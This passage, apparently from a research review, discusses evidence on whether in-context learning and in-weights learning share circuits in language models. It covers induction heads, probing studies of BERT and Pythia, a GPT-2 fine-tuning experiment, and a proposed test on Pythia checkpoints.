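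The experiment doesn't rule out every kind of shared part. HAPAX reduces the training signal for copying, but a model still has other reasons to learn previous-token heads, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which already contained previous-token heads, and put it into a model with random initial weights. The highest induction score in the untrained later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of training. The initial weights may already favour certain heads for matching, and an early layer can supply the previous-token information those heads need.

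Both models were also weak at these tasks, averaging around 20% accuracy. Şahin and colleagues found similar trends in two further training runs and in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but more demanding tasks might depend on induction in ways these tests can't detect.

### Unfamiliar words during pretraining

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) provides the language-model evidence closest to a handover from context to memory. It studies structural ICL, a strict form of ICL in which the network can solve a task even when one of the words is a random vector it has never seen. The weights contain no information about that word, so the network can only use the word's place in the context. The paper contrasts this with conditional ICL, in which the words are familiar.

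Their main test used BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, at many points during its pretraining. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors, to tell nouns from adjectives. They then tested the probe on sentences of the form "The dog is happy", with the noun and adjective replaced by random vectors. The probe's accuracy rose sharply early in pretraining and fell to chance by the end.

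Another test swapped the noun and the adjective, as in "The happy is dog". The position of "happy" suggests a noun, but the word appeared many times as an adjective in pretraining. As pretraining went on, the probe's answers increasingly followed the word's usual role instead of its position. This resembles the falling Flip score in the labelling network. The model's middle layers, which can use the context, also lost some of their advantage over its word vectors, which can't, and they lost it faster for common words than for rare ones.

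Early in pretraining, probes could read a word's part of speech best from later layers, but by the end they could read it from the earliest ones. Anand and colleagues found the same shift for several other grammatical properties. This roughly parallels the labelling network, which stored its associations mostly in the input embeddings and the first layer. But a probe shows only that a layer contains the information, not that the model uses it there.

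They repeated the test for structural ICL on Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next word, using syllogisms:

All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …

Y and Z were letters, and X was either a letter or a random vector. When X was a letter, the model became almost perfect at choosing Z over Y. When X was a random vector, its accuracy peaked early and then fell below chance.

Falling below chance means that the model could still use the context but came to prefer Y, the letter that followed "All X are" in the first premise. An induction head would copy that letter. The model may therefore have kept a simple way of using the context and lost a more complex one, or copying may have begun to outweigh the correct inference.

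The random vectors also become less like the model's other inputs during training. In a small network trained on a similar artificial task, Anand and colleagues found that the learned word vectors moved far from random ones and formed separate groups for nouns and adjectives. Structural ICL disappeared at about the same time. A circuit could therefore remain in the network but lose the ability to process unfamiliar inputs.

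A fine-tuning experiment on GPT-2 large makes this more plausible. Anand and colleagues trained the model for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, with about 10% of the tokens replaced by random vectors. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unfamiliar X rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy on ordinary syllogisms hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the same text without the random vectors did not help. Since the text was not designed to teach syllogisms, much of the circuit was probably in place before fine-tuning, and the model mainly had to learn to handle unfamiliar vectors.

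Anand and colleagues could also keep structural ICL from fading in their small networks by resetting all the word vectors every 1,000 steps. This forced the network to use the context, but it also prevented IWL. When they stopped the resets partway through training, the network memorised common words and still used the context for rare and unseen ones. The L2 penalty that had preserved ICL in 2023 did not preserve structural ICL. The effect of the resets fits the idea that what a network stores in its word vectors helps decide which strategy its later layers carry out. Anand and colleagues did not trace those later layers, so their evidence for a handover comes from probes, the networks' answers and the effects of changing the training method.

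### The missing test in pretrained models

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test whether ICL and IWL share a circuit in a pretrained language model. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from language models but compared two mechanisms that both use the context. Anand and colleagues compared context with memory but did not look for the heads responsible. Researchers could combine the two approaches using the public Pythia checkpoints. They could look for heads that matter both when a model follows the context over its memory and when it follows its memory over the context, then put the later layers of one checkpoint on top of the earlier layers of another. If swapping the earlier layers changed the preference for context or memory, the handover would resemble the one in the labelling network.
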